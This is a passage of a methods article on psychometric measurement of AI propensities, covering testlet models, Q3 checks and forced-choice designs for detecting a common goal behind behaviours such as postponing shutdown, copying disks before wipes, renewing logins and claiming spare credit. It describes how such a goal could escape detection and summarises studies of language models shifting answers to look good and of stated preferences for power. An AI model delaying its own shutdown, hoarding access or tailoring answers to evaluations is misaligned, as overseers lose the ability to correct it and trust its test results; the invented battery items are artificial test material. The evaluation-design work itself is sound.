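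The same model can be written in terms of φ = θ + γ, the respondent's leaning in one scenario. Each scenario then has an ordinary 2PL with φ in place of θ, and the five leanings correlate because they all contain θ. If θ has a variance of 1 and each γ has a variance of 2, any two leanings correlate at 1 / (1 + 2), or one third. Kadhem and Nikoloulopoulos (2021), in *Bi-factor and second-order copula models for item response data*, describe a model of this form, in which items depend on group factors and the group factors depend on a general one. They show that it is a special case of the bifactor model.

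So the testlet model fits equally well whether an analyst describes systems as having one general pull that varies a little by scenario or five separate leanings that happen to be related. But it can estimate how closely the leanings are related, which a one-dimensional fit does not show.

### How scenarios inflate reliability and eigenvalues

Many researchers report Cronbach's alpha as evidence that a set of items measures one thing. For n items it is

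alpha = n/(n − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Alpha is high when the items correlate with one another on average, whatever makes them correlate.

Suppose the answers in the invented battery come from continuous latent responses, the unobserved leanings that tetrachoric correlations describe. Each has a variance of 1, and any two correlate at 0.6 if they belong to the same scenario and at 0.2 if they don't. In the bifactor model, items from different scenarios share only the general trait, so the general trait accounts for the 0.2. For items from the same scenario, the scenario factor accounts for the other 0.4.

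The variance of the total score is the sum of all 400 entries in the correlation matrix. The diagonal contributes 20. Each item shares a scenario with three others, which adds 20 × 3 × 0.6 = 36, and is in a different scenario from the remaining 16, which adds 20 × 16 × 0.2 = 64, for a total of 120. Alpha is therefore 20/19 × (1 − 20/120), or 0.88, which most researchers would consider good.

The general trait contributes 0.2 to each of the 400 entries, or 80 in all, which is 0.67 of the variance of the total score. The five scenarios contribute another 32 and the individual items 8. A third of the variance in total scores therefore comes from sources other than the trait the analyst wants to measure, although alpha seems to imply a figure of 12%.

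Alpha can be fairly high even without a general trait. If the correlation between scenarios falls to zero, a system's leaning in one scenario predicts nothing about its behaviour in the other four. But if the correlation within scenarios stays at 0.6, the total variance is 56 and alpha is still 0.68.

An uneven battery can be even more misleading. Suppose 12 of the 20 items share one scenario and correlate at 0.6, while the other eight are uncorrelated with them and with each other. The largest eigenvalue is 1 + 11 × 0.6 = 7.6, and the next is 1. One eigenvalue far above the rest is the textbook sign of a single dimension, and one dimension does explain every correlation in this matrix, but that dimension is a leaning within one scenario.

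| Battery of 20 items | Alpha | Share of total-score variance from a general trait | Largest eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five scenarios, 0.6 within and 0.2 between | 0.88 | 0.67 | 6, then four of 2 |
| Five scenarios, 0.6 within and 0 between | 0.68 | 0 | five of 2.8 |
| 12 items in one scenario at 0.6, eight unrelated items | 0.84 | 0 | 7.6, then 1 |

All these figures describe latent responses. Recorded answers, scored zero or one, correlate less strongly. If, on each item, half the respondents choose the keyed option, latent correlations of 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.41 and 0.13 between recorded answers. Alpha drops to 0.81 and the general trait's share to about 0.60. The figures would drop further if the proportion choosing the keyed option were closer to zero or one.

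The invented scenarios also have unusually strong testlet effects. Correlations of 0.6 and 0.2 imply a testlet variance of 2, twice the variance of θ. The largest testlet variance in DeMars's simulations was 1.44, and some testlets had zero variance.

DeMars simulated 2,000 people's answers to tests made of five-item testlets, then estimated each person's general trait with and without allowing for the testlets. She measured true reliability as the squared correlation between the estimates and the known values. On 25 items, a model that ignored the testlets gave an estimated reliability of 0.827, but the true reliability was 0.775. The bifactor model, which allows for the testlets, gave an estimate of 0.795, and the true reliability was 0.792. On the real mathematics test, ignoring the testlets raised the estimated reliability from 0.75 to 0.80.

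On both PISA tests, the scores from the different models correlated at 0.99 or higher, so someone who only wants to rank systems may reasonably ignore a moderate scenario effect, provided that no scenario dominates the battery. But even if the ranking stays the same, the analyst may be too confident in it. Bradlow and his colleagues give the example of an adaptive test that ends once the standard error is small enough. If the model ignores dependence between items, the calculated standard error shrinks too quickly and the test stops too early.

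Shared scenarios also distort the estimated discriminations, in a direction that depends on how evenly the items are divided among scenarios. DeMars's testlets were all the same size, and ignoring them made the estimates too low, by up to about 0.3. In the battery with 12 items in one scenario, θ measures the leaning in that scenario. Those 12 items get discriminations of about 2.1 and the other eight get zero, so routinely dropping weak items would remove every item from outside the scenario.

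### Looking for dependence with Q3

The most common check for local dependence is the Q3 statistic, which the psychometrician Wendy Yen proposed in 1984. The analyst fits a one-dimensional model and estimates each respondent's θ. She subtracts the predicted probability from each answer, which leaves a residual:

residual = y − P(θ)

Q3 for two items is the correlation of their residuals across respondents. A strongly positive Q3 shows that the two items have something in common besides θ. Jo and colleagues used the same kind of residual to compare pairs of language models instead of pairs of items.

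The expected value of Q3 is negative even for items that are independent given θ. The analyst estimates θ from the same answers, so each respondent's residuals nearly cancel out. If the residuals of n items have equal variances and add up to exactly zero for every respondent, their average correlation is −1/(n − 1), which is about −0.05 for 20 items and −0.11 for ten. *Table 23.99 Largest residual correlations for items*, a manual page for the Rasch analysis program Winsteps, repeats Yen's suggestion to add 1/(L − 1) to each value, where L is the number of items in the test.

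Researchers have not agreed on how large a Q3 should cause concern. Christensen and colleagues found published studies with cutoffs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, often with no reason given. *Cross-cultural adaptation and validation of a Moroccan Arabic version*, a study of a questionnaire on nicotine dependence, used a cutoff of 0.20, and the pair of items with the highest Q3 passed at 0.196. *Examining Clinical Opinion and Experience Regarding Utilization of Plain Radiography*, a survey of chiropractors, had values as high as 0.26, above that cutoff, and also concluded that its items were independent.

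The invented battery falls in the disputed range. In the version with latent correlations of 0.6 and 0.2, if half the respondents take each keyed option, removing the total score from the zeros and ones leaves correlations of about 0.25 between items in the same scenario and −0.11 between items in different ones. A researcher would flag all 30 pairs that share a scenario with a cutoff of 0.2 but none with a cutoff of 0.3, even though scenarios account for over a quarter of the variance of the latent total.

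Christensen and his colleagues simulated 10,000 data sets without dependence for each of 204 combinations of test length, sample size and other features to find out what Q3 values to expect by chance. The largest Q3 tended to rise with the number of items and fall with the number of respondents, so no single cutoff suited every case. The results were more stable when they compared the largest Q3 with the average. *Rasch analysis for development and reduction of Symptom Questionnaire for Visual Dysfunctions* adopts the rule from their work that a Q3 more than 0.2 above the average suggests dependence.

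That rule would give many false alarms in a small study of AI systems. Their simulations used at least 200 respondents. With 100 respondents, chance alone gives each Q3 a standard deviation of about 0.1. A battery of 20 items has 190 pairs, and the largest Q3 among them will typically be about 0.27 above the average even when every item is independent. It is better to find the cutoff by simulating from the fitted model, as Christensen and his colleagues recommend. An analyst would judge a second eigenvalue the same way.

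In a scenario-based battery, the analyst also knows in advance which pairs of items may be dependent. She can compare the average Q3 of the 30 pairs that share a scenario with the average of the 160 that don't. These averages are much less noisy than the maximum Q3, so comparing them can detect scenario effects too small to see in any individual pair.

A high Q3 doesn't always justify deleting an item. *Development and Psychometric Assessment of a Measurement Instrument for Functioning*, a study of women with breast cancer, found an adjusted Q3 of 0.703 between questions about numbness at rest and numbness during activity. Its researchers judged the questions related but distinct. A scenario battery could contain similar pairs, such as one item on postponing a shutdown and another on asking a colleague to postpone it.

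A low Q3 also does not rule out a scenario effect. In the battery with 12 items in one scenario, the one-dimensional model fits perfectly, so Q3 stays at its baseline for every pair of items. The analyst can detect the effect only by noticing that all the discriminating items come from the same scenario.

### Q3 results for language models

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, report Q3 for five capability benchmarks. They had good reason to check for dependence because their adaptive test stops once the standard error of a model's ability estimate is small enough. They estimated each benchmark's item parameters from between 3,467 and 4,680 language models.

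| Benchmark | Subject | Mean Q3 | Pairs with adjusted Q3 above 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| WinoGrande | Common-sense reasoning | 0.007 | 0.8% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a passage continues | 0.004 | 1.0% |
| ARC | Science questions | 0.011 | 1.1% |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 0.011 | 2.1% |

The researchers conclude that local independence holds reasonably well and that the few exceptions probably come from shared templates or overlapping topics. That seems right for these benchmarks, because the questions are mostly self-contained and there are enough models to keep chance correlations small.

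However, the results provide little information about a battery built from scenarios. The mean Q3 is close to zero in almost any long test because the residuals nearly cancel out. In the invented battery it is −0.05, exactly the baseline, even though the scenario effects are very strong.

The share of item pairs with high Q3 values can also be small when every item is in a testlet. Li and colleagues kept 839 ARC items. If those items had come in groups of four, each would have shared a scenario with three of the other 838, so only 0.36% of all pairs would have been within a scenario. All of those pairs could have had a high Q3 without pushing the overall share above 1%. In a 20-item battery with five scenarios of four items each, 16% of pairs are within a scenario.

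The researchers had also removed items whose correlation with the total score was below 0.1. This is sensible in an ability test, but in a test for a single goal it would tend to hide the dependence between items that share a scenario, because an item whose answers depend mainly on its scenario may correlate only weakly with the total.

Fitting a testlet model to a propensity battery and reporting the variance for each scenario would give direct evidence of how large scenario effects are in AI choices. An arXiv search for testlet models in language-model evaluation found none. The search didn't target propensity items, so such a fit may exist, but for now we know of no published estimates that show whether these effects are typically large or small.

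### Modelling, summing and spreading the items

An analyst who already has the data can fit the testlet or bifactor model, which uses every answer and separates the general dimension from the scenario dimensions but needs enough items and respondents. Kadhem and Nikoloulopoulos explain why the number of items per scenario matters. With only one item in a scenario, the model can't separate the scenario's dimension from that item's noise. With two, the scenario adds only one correlation to the data, which isn't enough to estimate two discriminations, so the analyst has to fix one. An unrestricted bifactor model therefore needs at least three items per scenario in practice.

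The number of respondents is a more serious obstacle. In *Item Parameter Recovery for the Two-Parameter Testlet Model with Different Estimation Methods*, Luo (2018) tested three ways of fitting the 2PL testlet model to 30 items in six testlets. The methods were about equally accurate overall, but some had trouble reaching a solution when both the sample and the testlet effects were small. Even the smallest sample had 500 respondents, and few evaluators have that many distinct AI systems. Persona prompts would add rows to the data but would change what θ means.

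Fox, Wenzel and Klotzke point out another weakness of testlet models in *The Bayesian Covariance Structure Model for Testlets*. The models allow only positive associations within a testlet, because they represent the association as a variance, which can't be negative. A system that takes one liberty and then holds back would produce negative associations. The variance estimate would then be near zero, and the analyst might wrongly conclude that the answers were independent.

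Summing the answers within each scenario is simpler. The 20 items become five scores from 0 to 4, and the analyst fits a model for ordered responses, such as the generalised partial credit model. Any dependence within a scenario is then contained in a single score, so it can't be mistaken for a general trait. In DeMars's simulations with 25 items, the estimated reliability under this approach was 0.765, and the true value was 0.761. The scores were slightly less accurate than those from the bifactor model, which had a reliability of 0.792, because a sum doesn't record which items a respondent chose.

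The invented battery shows why summing works. Calculating alpha from the five scenario totals instead of the 20 items gives

5/4 × (1 − 56/120) = 0.67

which is exactly the general trait's share. When the scenarios are unrelated, the same calculation gives zero. Anyone with a published correlation matrix can do this in a few minutes, without fitting an item response model at all. But with five scores there are only ten correlations left, and the analyst can no longer see whether one item in a scenario behaves differently from the other three.

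A battery that doesn't exist yet can avoid the problem by using more scenarios. The table applies the same latent correlations to different designs.

| Design | General trait's share of total-score variance |
|---|---|
| Five scenarios, one item each | 0.56 |
| Five scenarios, four items each | 0.67 |
| Five scenarios, unlimited items each | 0.71 |
| Twenty scenarios, one item each | 0.83 |

Adding items to the same five scenarios soon stops helping, because the scenario effects don't average out. A thousand questions about the same server retirement would show only how a system behaves in that situation. With 20 items spread over 20 scenarios, each scenario effect influences only one item, so the effects average out across items like other noise.

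Twenty scenarios take longer to write, and for agents that use tools each may need its own working environment. One item per scenario also prevents the analyst from measuring the scenario effects, though she doesn't need to if she only wants the general dimension. Having several scenarios for each type of behaviour also makes it possible to check predictions on whole scenarios that the model hasn't seen. (Forced-choice items bring a different kind of dependence, since choosing one option in a block means rejecting the others.)

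### Crossing behaviours with scenarios

None of these remedies shows what causes a scenario effect. In the invented battery, the keyed options in the server items are mostly about staying switched on, those in the budget items about computing credit, and those in the permissions items about authority. Systems whose only goal is to avoid shutdown would take the keyed option on items 9 to 12 more often than their θ predicts, but so would systems that misread the retirement notice.

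In the testlet model, let γ be a system's reading of the server scenario and g the strength of its narrow goal. The probability of the keyed option on a server item depends on

a(θ + γ + g − b)

The goal and the reading both affect only the server items, so every probability depends on γ and g only through their sum. A system with γ = 1 and g = 0 will answer exactly like one with γ = 0 and g = 1, and more server items, more systems or repeated runs won't distinguish them. The fitted testlet variance is the variance of γ + g.

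*Instrumental Choices* has the same limitation. The models took most of their shortcuts in three of its tasks, but each task has a different shortcut. The models could have been drawn to those three shortcuts, or something else about the three tasks could have made any shortcut attractive.

To separate the two explanations, the evaluator needs to put each behaviour into several scenarios. This is a crossed design. With four behaviours in each of five scenarios, it still takes 20 items. Two of the five scenarios might look like this:

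| Scenario | Keep a login | Take spare credit | Delay its own shutdown | Keep data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of a project | Renew the database login | Claim the project's unspent credit | Leave its session running after the handover | Save a private copy of the figures |
| Server retirement | Extend its login on the old server | Claim the old server's credit | Postpone the shutdown | Copy the disk before the wipe |

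A system that has misread the retirement notice should now be more likely to choose all four keyed options in the server row. A system that aims only to stay switched on should delay its shutdown in every scenario and otherwise behave normally.

Suppose again that the general trait contributes 0.2 to every latent correlation, and that scenarios and narrow goals together add 0.4. In one world, scenarios supply 0.3 of this and narrow goals 0.1. In the other, the amounts are the other way round. The original battery gives 0.6 within scenarios and 0.2 between them in both worlds. The crossed battery gives different results:

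| Pair of items | Mostly scenario effects | Mostly narrow goals |
|---|---|---|
| Same scenario, different behaviour | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Same behaviour, different scenario | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Nothing shared | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The full model for a crossed design gives every item a general dimension, a scenario dimension and a behaviour dimension:

a(θ + γ + δ − b)

where δ (delta) is the respondent's extra leaning toward one behaviour wherever it occurs. This is no longer a bifactor model, because each item belongs to two overlapping groups. Fitting it is harder. Bifactor software saves a great deal of computation by dealing with one group at a time, and it can't do so when the groups overlap. With a small sample, comparing the three average correlations may be as much as the data can support.

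Even with crossing, an evaluator who has only one item in each cell of the table can't distinguish a tendency specific to that cell from a quirk in the item's wording. For example, a system might appear to delay its shutdown only when a server is about to be retired, and not at the end of a project. To tell whether the scenario or the wording caused this, the evaluator would need at least two differently worded items per cell, or 40 in all.

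The item writer should also vary how she describes each behaviour from scenario to scenario. If every shutdown item contains the phrase "keep the process running", a habit of choosing that phrase will produce the same correlations across scenarios as a goal of staying switched on. Some combinations of scenario and behaviour may be hard to write naturally. For example, a shift handover gives a system few plausible reasons to claim computing credit, and an option that looks out of place may get unusual responses for that reason alone. It is probably better to leave out such a combination than to force it, since the comparison works as long as each behaviour appears in several scenarios and each scenario contains several behaviours.

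## Forced-choice items

In a forced-choice item, the respondent must pick between options that express different tendencies. For example, the system may have time for only one more action before its session closes, and it can either renew its database login or claim the project's unspent credit. In the crossed battery, by contrast, a system can take all 20 keyed options, because claiming spare credit on one item doesn't stop it from renewing a login on another.

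Psychologists use forced-choice items because people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content and to present themselves well. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2012), in *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, point out that respondents cannot endorse every statement when they must choose between them, and that grouping equally desirable statements may also reduce flattering answers. AI evaluators have a similar reason to use the format. If some systems are readier than others to act, that readiness could raise their keyed rates throughout the invented battery, but it favours neither option when both are actions.

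### Counting picks

*Integration of the Forced-Choice Questionnaire and the Likert Scale* explains that the traditional score for a tendency is the number of times the respondent chose an option expressing it. Suppose a battery has 20 two-option items covering five tendencies: keeping access, gathering resources, staying switched on, holding authority and keeping data. Each of the ten possible pairs of tendencies appears in two items, so each tendency appears in eight.

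Every system makes 20 picks, so its five scores add up to 20. Scores that have the same total for every respondent are called ipsative. These scores show which tendencies are strongest within one system, but no system can score above average on all five.

The constant sum also forces the scores to correlate negatively. The total has zero variance because it never changes. If each score has variance v and the average correlation between them is r, the variance of the total is

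5v + 20rv = 0, so r = −0.25

When forced-choice scores add up to the same total for every respondent, the average correlation between k equally variable scales is −1/(k − 1), the formula that *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)* gives. The average is −0.5 with three scales and about −0.03 with 30.

Systems that choose by tossing a coin produce the same result. Each score is the sum of eight tosses with a variance of 0.25 each, so its variance is 2. Each pair of tendencies is compared in two items, where choosing one means rejecting the other, so their scores have a covariance of −0.5 and a correlation of −0.25. An analyst who saw that all ten correlations were −0.25 might report that the systems have five competing goals, even though they have no preferences.

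Counting picks also removes the pattern that a common goal would leave. When all ten correlations among the five scores are −0.25, the correlation matrix has four eigenvalues of 1.25 and one of zero. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the sum of the five scores, where a goal that raised all five tendencies equally would appear.

The scores' relations with outside measures are also distorted, because the covariances between the five scores and any other variable must sum to zero. Even if all five tendencies make systems more likely to take shortcuts in a separate test, at least one score will covary negatively with the shortcut rate, unless all five covariances are zero.

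Brown and Maydeu-Olivares demonstrate these effects with a questionnaire for sales and customer service staff that measures 16 traits using 128 statements in blocks of four. The 610 respondents rated every statement separately, and also chose the statements in each block that were most and least like them. The average correlation between traits was 0.22 in the ratings and −0.07 in the counts, which is the value the formula gives for 16 scales. The ratings produced components such as "Agreeableness", and the counts produced contrasts such as "Drive versus Agreeableness".

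### Latent utilities

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2011), in *Item Response Modeling of Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, replace counting with a model of the choice itself. They build on the work of the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who published his law of comparative judgment in 1927. Each option has a latent utility, an unobserved value for the respondent, and the respondent picks the option with the larger one. For option i, which expresses tendency A, the utility is

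tᵢ = μᵢ + λᵢθ_A + εᵢ

Here μᵢ is the option's average appeal, and λᵢ is its loading, which measures how much the appeal rises with θ_A. The term εᵢ covers everything else about the option that attracts or repels this respondent. It follows a normal distribution with variance ψᵢ².

If option k expresses tendency B, the respondent picks i over k when tᵢ − tₖ is positive. That difference is

(μᵢ − μₖ) + λᵢθ_A − λₖθ_B + (εᵢ − εₖ)

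The final bracket has variance ψᵢ² + ψₖ², so the probability of picking i is

P = Φ( (μᵢ − μₖ + λᵢθ_A − λₖθ_B) / √(ψᵢ² + ψₖ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has almost the same S-shape as the logistic curve in the 2PL. The result is a compensatory model with two dimensions, and when both loadings are positive, one of its discriminations is negative.

If both loadings are 1, the options have the same average appeal, and each ψ² is 0.5, the formula becomes Φ(θ_A − θ_B). A system at (2, 0) then picks the first option with probability 0.98. Systems at (2, 2) and (0, 0) both pick it half the time, so the item can't distinguish them. Giving one option more average appeal wouldn't help, because it would change both systems' probabilities equally.

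If all the loadings in the 20-item battery are equal, adding 2 to all five of a system's tendencies leaves every probability unchanged. A system with an unusually strong pull toward access, resources, authority, data and continued operation can therefore have the same answer probabilities as an average one. This is probably the difference that a safety evaluation most needs to detect.

Unequal loadings preserve some information about absolute trait levels. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares simulated loadings between 0.65 and 0.95 and set each ψ² to 1 − λ². If one option has a loading of 0.95, the other has a loading of 0.65, and their average appeal is equal, a system at (2, 2) picks the option with the higher loading with probability 0.77, compared with 0.50 for a system at (0, 0).

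A more reliable remedy is to include some pairs in which one option becomes less attractive as its tendency rises. For example, the system might choose between renewing its login and deleting its own copy of the customer file. With loadings of 1 and −1, the probability of renewing is Φ(θ_A + θ_B), where θ_B is now the pull toward keeping data. This probability is 0.50 when both tendencies are 0 and almost 1 when both are 2. Pairs whose loadings have the same sign measure the difference between the two tendencies, and pairs whose loadings have opposite signs measure their sum, so a battery with both kinds can estimate each tendency.

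Brown and Maydeu-Olivares tested this with 1,000 simulated respondents, two traits and either 12 or 24 pairs. The table shows the approximate correlations between the estimated and true positions.

| Correlation between the traits | All options point the same way | Half the pairs opposed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.79 | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.87 to 0.92 |

Doubling the number of pairs barely helped when all the options were keyed in the same direction. If two traits correlate at 0.5, even a perfect measure of the difference between them would correlate at only 0.5 with either one. This problem is likely to arise in a search for a single goal, because a goal that strengthens several tendencies makes them correlate positively.

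Researchers disagree about how far the model solves the problem for questionnaires without opposed pairs. The sales staff questionnaire has none, but Brown and Maydeu-Olivares found that applying the model to the respondents' picks restored much of the lost variation. Each person's average across the 16 standardised scores ranged from −1.56 to 1.44 in the ratings, from −0.13 to 0.12 in the counts, and from −1.22 to 1.03 under the model. The average correlation between traits rose to 0.12 under the model, a little over half of the 0.22 in the ratings.

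Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020) are less optimistic in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*. In their simulations, Thurstonian estimates from questionnaires whose items were all keyed in the same direction remained partly ipsative even with 30 traits, and reliability was insufficient in most of the realistic conditions. The sales questionnaire results don't contradict this, because an average correlation of 0.12 suggests a partial recovery. A battery with five related tendencies and no opposed pairs would be harder than either case.

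### One goal behind both options

So far each option in a pair has reflected its own tendency. Now suppose both options reflect a single goal, staying in operation. The system can postpone its shutdown or copy its working files to another machine. Each unit increase in the goal's strength, G, raises the utility of postponing by 1.0 and the utility of copying by 0.9. The choice depends only on the difference between the two utilities, so with the same variances as before, the probability of postponing is Φ(0.1G).

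In another pair, the system can either postpone its shutdown or stop early and hand its remaining work to a replacement. If each unit of the goal lowers the utility of stopping early by 0.9, the probability of postponing is Φ(1.9G).

| Strength of the goal (G) | Postpone or copy files | Postpone or stop early |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.58 | above 0.99 |

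In 2PL terms, the first pair has a discrimination of about 0.17 and the second about 3.2. A low discrimination on a forced-choice item may mean only that the options serve the goal equally well. In the first pair, the goal of staying in operation accounts for much of the appeal of both options, but an analyst who saw the 0.17 in an item-parameter table would probably conclude that the item was unrelated to that goal and delete it.

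If every item paired two options that served the goal about equally, the responses would hide the goal almost completely. They would vary mainly with other preferences between the options, perhaps a habit of using certain tools, and the analyst would find several small dimensions or none. That result shouldn't count as evidence against a common goal. High discriminations are also harder to interpret than usual. If the goal raised the appeal of one option by 1.5 and the other by 0.5, the item would discriminate well, but a system that picked the second option might still have a strong goal.

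Opposed pairs reveal the goal, but a cautious system can often tell which answer looks better. Another way to fix the absolute level is to keep some ordinary items, in which the alternative to the keyed option expresses none of the tendencies. If that alternative has a loading of zero, the probability of choosing the keyed option depends only on the keyed tendency. Ordinary items are open to the biases that forced choice was meant to remove, so a battery needs both ordinary and forced-choice items, and a disagreement between them is worth investigating.

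### Larger blocks and option order

An evaluator can also offer three or more options and ask the system to rank them. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares convert each ranking into comparisons between pairs. A block of three gives three comparisons and a block of four gives six, so the same options provide more information. In their simulations with five traits and 60 statements, some pointing in opposite directions, the correlation between true and estimated positions rose from 0.89 with pairs to 0.93 with blocks of three and 0.94 with blocks of four.

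The comparisons within a block aren't independent, even when the respondents' positions are known. If a system ranks access above credit and credit above data, it must rank access above data. Only six of the eight patterns of three answers can occur. Anything specific to the access option (its ε) also affects both comparisons that include access.

Random rankings of access, credit and data show how strong this effect is. Access beats credit in half of the rankings and beats data in half. If these comparisons were independent, access would beat both in a quarter of the rankings, but it does so in a third because each option comes first equally often. The two recorded comparisons therefore correlate at 0.33, even though the rankings reflect no tendency to favor any option. Ranking alone creates this correlation, which resembles a testlet effect.

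Brown and Maydeu-Olivares allow for these correlated errors when they estimate loadings but ignore them when they estimate respondents' positions. Ignoring them overstated reliability by only 2% or 3% when some options pointed in opposite directions. When every option pointed the same way, the estimated reliability for blocks of three was about 0.87 and the true reliability was about 0.75, mostly because the absolute levels were missing.

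Blocks are efficient, but Jansen and Schulze (2023) note in *Linear Factor Analytic Thurstonian Forced-Choice Models* that blocks simplify the original models. With AI systems, an evaluator can instead present each pair in a fresh session. This takes more runs and adds an error term for each comparison, but it can reveal contradictory preferences that a ranking would hide, such as choosing access over credit, credit over data, and data over access.

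Some systems may also favour whichever option comes first. If the access option always comes first, those systems will seem to prefer access, and differences in how strongly systems favour the first option will look like a latent dimension. Randomising the order turns this bias into noise, and asking every question in both orders balances it exactly.

Balancing the option order can still make two different systems look alike. A system that always answers "A" will pick access in half of the runs, and a system that values access and credit equally will do so in about half. The analyst can tell them apart if she has recorded the option order with each response. The first system always picks access when it is listed first and never when it is listed second, while the second system picks it about half the time in either position. She can then add a term to the utility difference for each respondent's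 tendency to choose the first option.

### Matching options for desirability

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) tested whether forced choice prevents language models from giving answers that make them look good. They used statements about the Big Five personality traits (agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness). Earlier work had found that models recognise such questionnaires as evaluations and shift their answers toward socially desirable profiles.

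GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first rated the desirability of each of 98 statements 30 times on a scale from 1 to 9. In a separate check on 100 adjectives, each model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with ratings from people. An optimisation program then chose 30 pairs of statements that were about different traits but nearly equal in desirability. The gap within a pair averaged 0.03 and was at most 0.18. One pair is "Accept people as they are" and "Enjoy hearing new ideas", both rated 8.75. Another is "Cut others to pieces" and "Dislike myself", rated 1.00 and 1.02.

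The respondents were 50 invented personas. The researchers drew a Big Five profile for each, using the trait correlations found in people, and turned it into a description with adjectives and words such as "extremely" or "a bit". Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played all 50 personas. The smallest were GPT-5 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5.

Each persona answered the same 60 statements in two formats. In one, it rated each statement separately on a seven-point scale. In the other, it compared statements in pairs on a seven-point scale, from the left one being much more accurate to the right one being much more accurate. The researchers randomised which statement appeared on the left. Each persona completed both formats twice, once when told to answer honestly and once when told to make a really good impression.

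The researchers scored the ratings with a model for ordered responses and the comparisons with an ordered version of the Thurstonian model. For each language model and trait, they then measured the distortion as

d = average shift from honest to fake-good / standard deviation of the shifts across personas

with the sign chosen so that a positive value means a more desirable profile. (A d of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that the trait moved by half of its own standard deviation. A small shift gives a large d if it is nearly the same for every persona.)

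| | Separate ratings | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of model and trait with a significant shift | 45 of 45 | 4 of 45 |
| Usual size of the distortion | above 0.5 for most models | below 0.5 for most models |
| Recovery of the intended profiles | often higher | mostly 0.50 or above |

The ratings were distorted about as much as people's responses are in studies that ask them to fake. Matched pairs reduced the distortion for every model, although for some models it remained too large to ignore. The count of four significant results makes the format look slightly better than it is, because with 50 personas and a correction for so many tests, a shift is significant only if d reaches roughly 0.5.

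Recovery is the correlation between the persona's intended traits and the estimated ones under the honest instruction. Okada and colleagues regard 0.50 as acceptable and 0.70 as strong. Ratings often gave higher recovery than matched pairs, but they also used 60 answers per persona instead of 30. The researchers therefore recommend ratings when honest answers are likely, and matched pairs when the respondent has a reason to look good.

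The way the statements are paired may also help explain the small distortion. In 12 of the 30 pairs, one statement indicates a high level of one trait and the other indicates a low level of a different trait, which should help to recover absolute levels. But all 12 involve neuroticism, for which a low level is desirable. If neuroticism is reverse-scored as emotional stability, the statements in every pair indicate either high levels of both traits or low levels of both. A respondent that moves equally far toward the desirable end of all five traits will therefore change its choices very little, and its scores will hardly move.

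The recovery figures can't rule this out. If a questionnaire measured each trait perfectly relative to the persona's own average but gave no information about that average, its scores would still correlate at 0.74 with each intended trait, given the correlations the researchers used to draw the personas. That is above their threshold for strong recovery.

This is acceptable for a personality profile, where the instruction to impress is a nuisance and the format removes most of its effect. A search for a single goal, however, aims to detect a common cause. The instruction is a known common cause that makes every desirable option more attractive, and its effect appeared in all 45 combinations with ratings but in only four with matched pairs. A goal that made every keyed option in a propensity battery more attractive could go undetected in the same way. Matching options for desirability is therefore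 safer when the battery also contains items that fix absolute levels.

The rows in the study's data are personas, and the researchers included no condition without one, so the study provides no evidence about whether the nine models have different personalities of their own. The researchers describe the scores as response tendencies under standard prompts, not as inner dispositions.

### Utilities fitted to a single system

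Thurstone's model can also describe one system at a time. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and put each pair in both orders. For each language model separately, they gave every outcome x a utility with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), so that

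P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

This is the earlier formula without θ. There is no position for the respondent because there is only one respondent.

| | Thurstonian item response model | Utility model |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents in one fit | Many | One |
| Main estimates | Each respondent's position on each tendency | The utility of each outcome |
| What good fit suggests | A few dimensions describe how respondents differ | One system ranks outcomes consistently |

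The fitted utilities predicted preferences more accurately for larger models. Mazeika and colleagues also counted cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. A system that tossed a coin for each comparison would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, while the largest models did so in fewer than 1%. The researchers conclude that these models have coherent value systems.

A system can be coherent in this sense without having a single goal. A system that always preferred the outcome with the shorter description would never have cyclic preferences, and a utility model would fit its choices perfectly. Mazeika and colleagues also report results that make such a shallow rule unlikely. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its possible results. The largest models also named their highest-utility outcome in over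 60% of open-ended questions. But a system could pass all these tests while caring about hundreds of unrelated things.

One of their analyses comes closer to testing for a common goal. They scored the outcomes by how much power each would give an AI, and correlated these scores with each model's utilities. For power that doesn't involve coercion, the correlation was moderately positive, with no clear trend as models became more capable. For coercive power, it became negative in more capable models, with some exceptions. This tests whether one feature helps explain many preferences within a system, and it works even if all systems have the same preferences. However, the models were stating preferences about described outcomes, and a stated preference for power might not affect what an agent does when its login is about to expire.

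The two kinds of model can easily lead to different conclusions. Ten copies of one coherent system would pass the utility tests but show no latent dimension. If ten systems each ranked outcomes coherently but in unrelated ways, no single dimension would describe them. Conversely, systems that often contradict themselves could still differ along a single dimension, if some pick the access option 45% of the time and others 55%.

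An analyst can connect the two approaches by making a table with one row of utilities per system and looking for dimensions in it. The comparisons determine only differences between utilities, so the table can't show whether one system values everything more than another does. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities became more alike as capability increased, and tentatively attributed this to overlapping training data. If the same is true of choices about access and resources, the most capable systems will have the least variation between them for an item response model to explain, however coherent each system is.

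## Estimating and comparing the models

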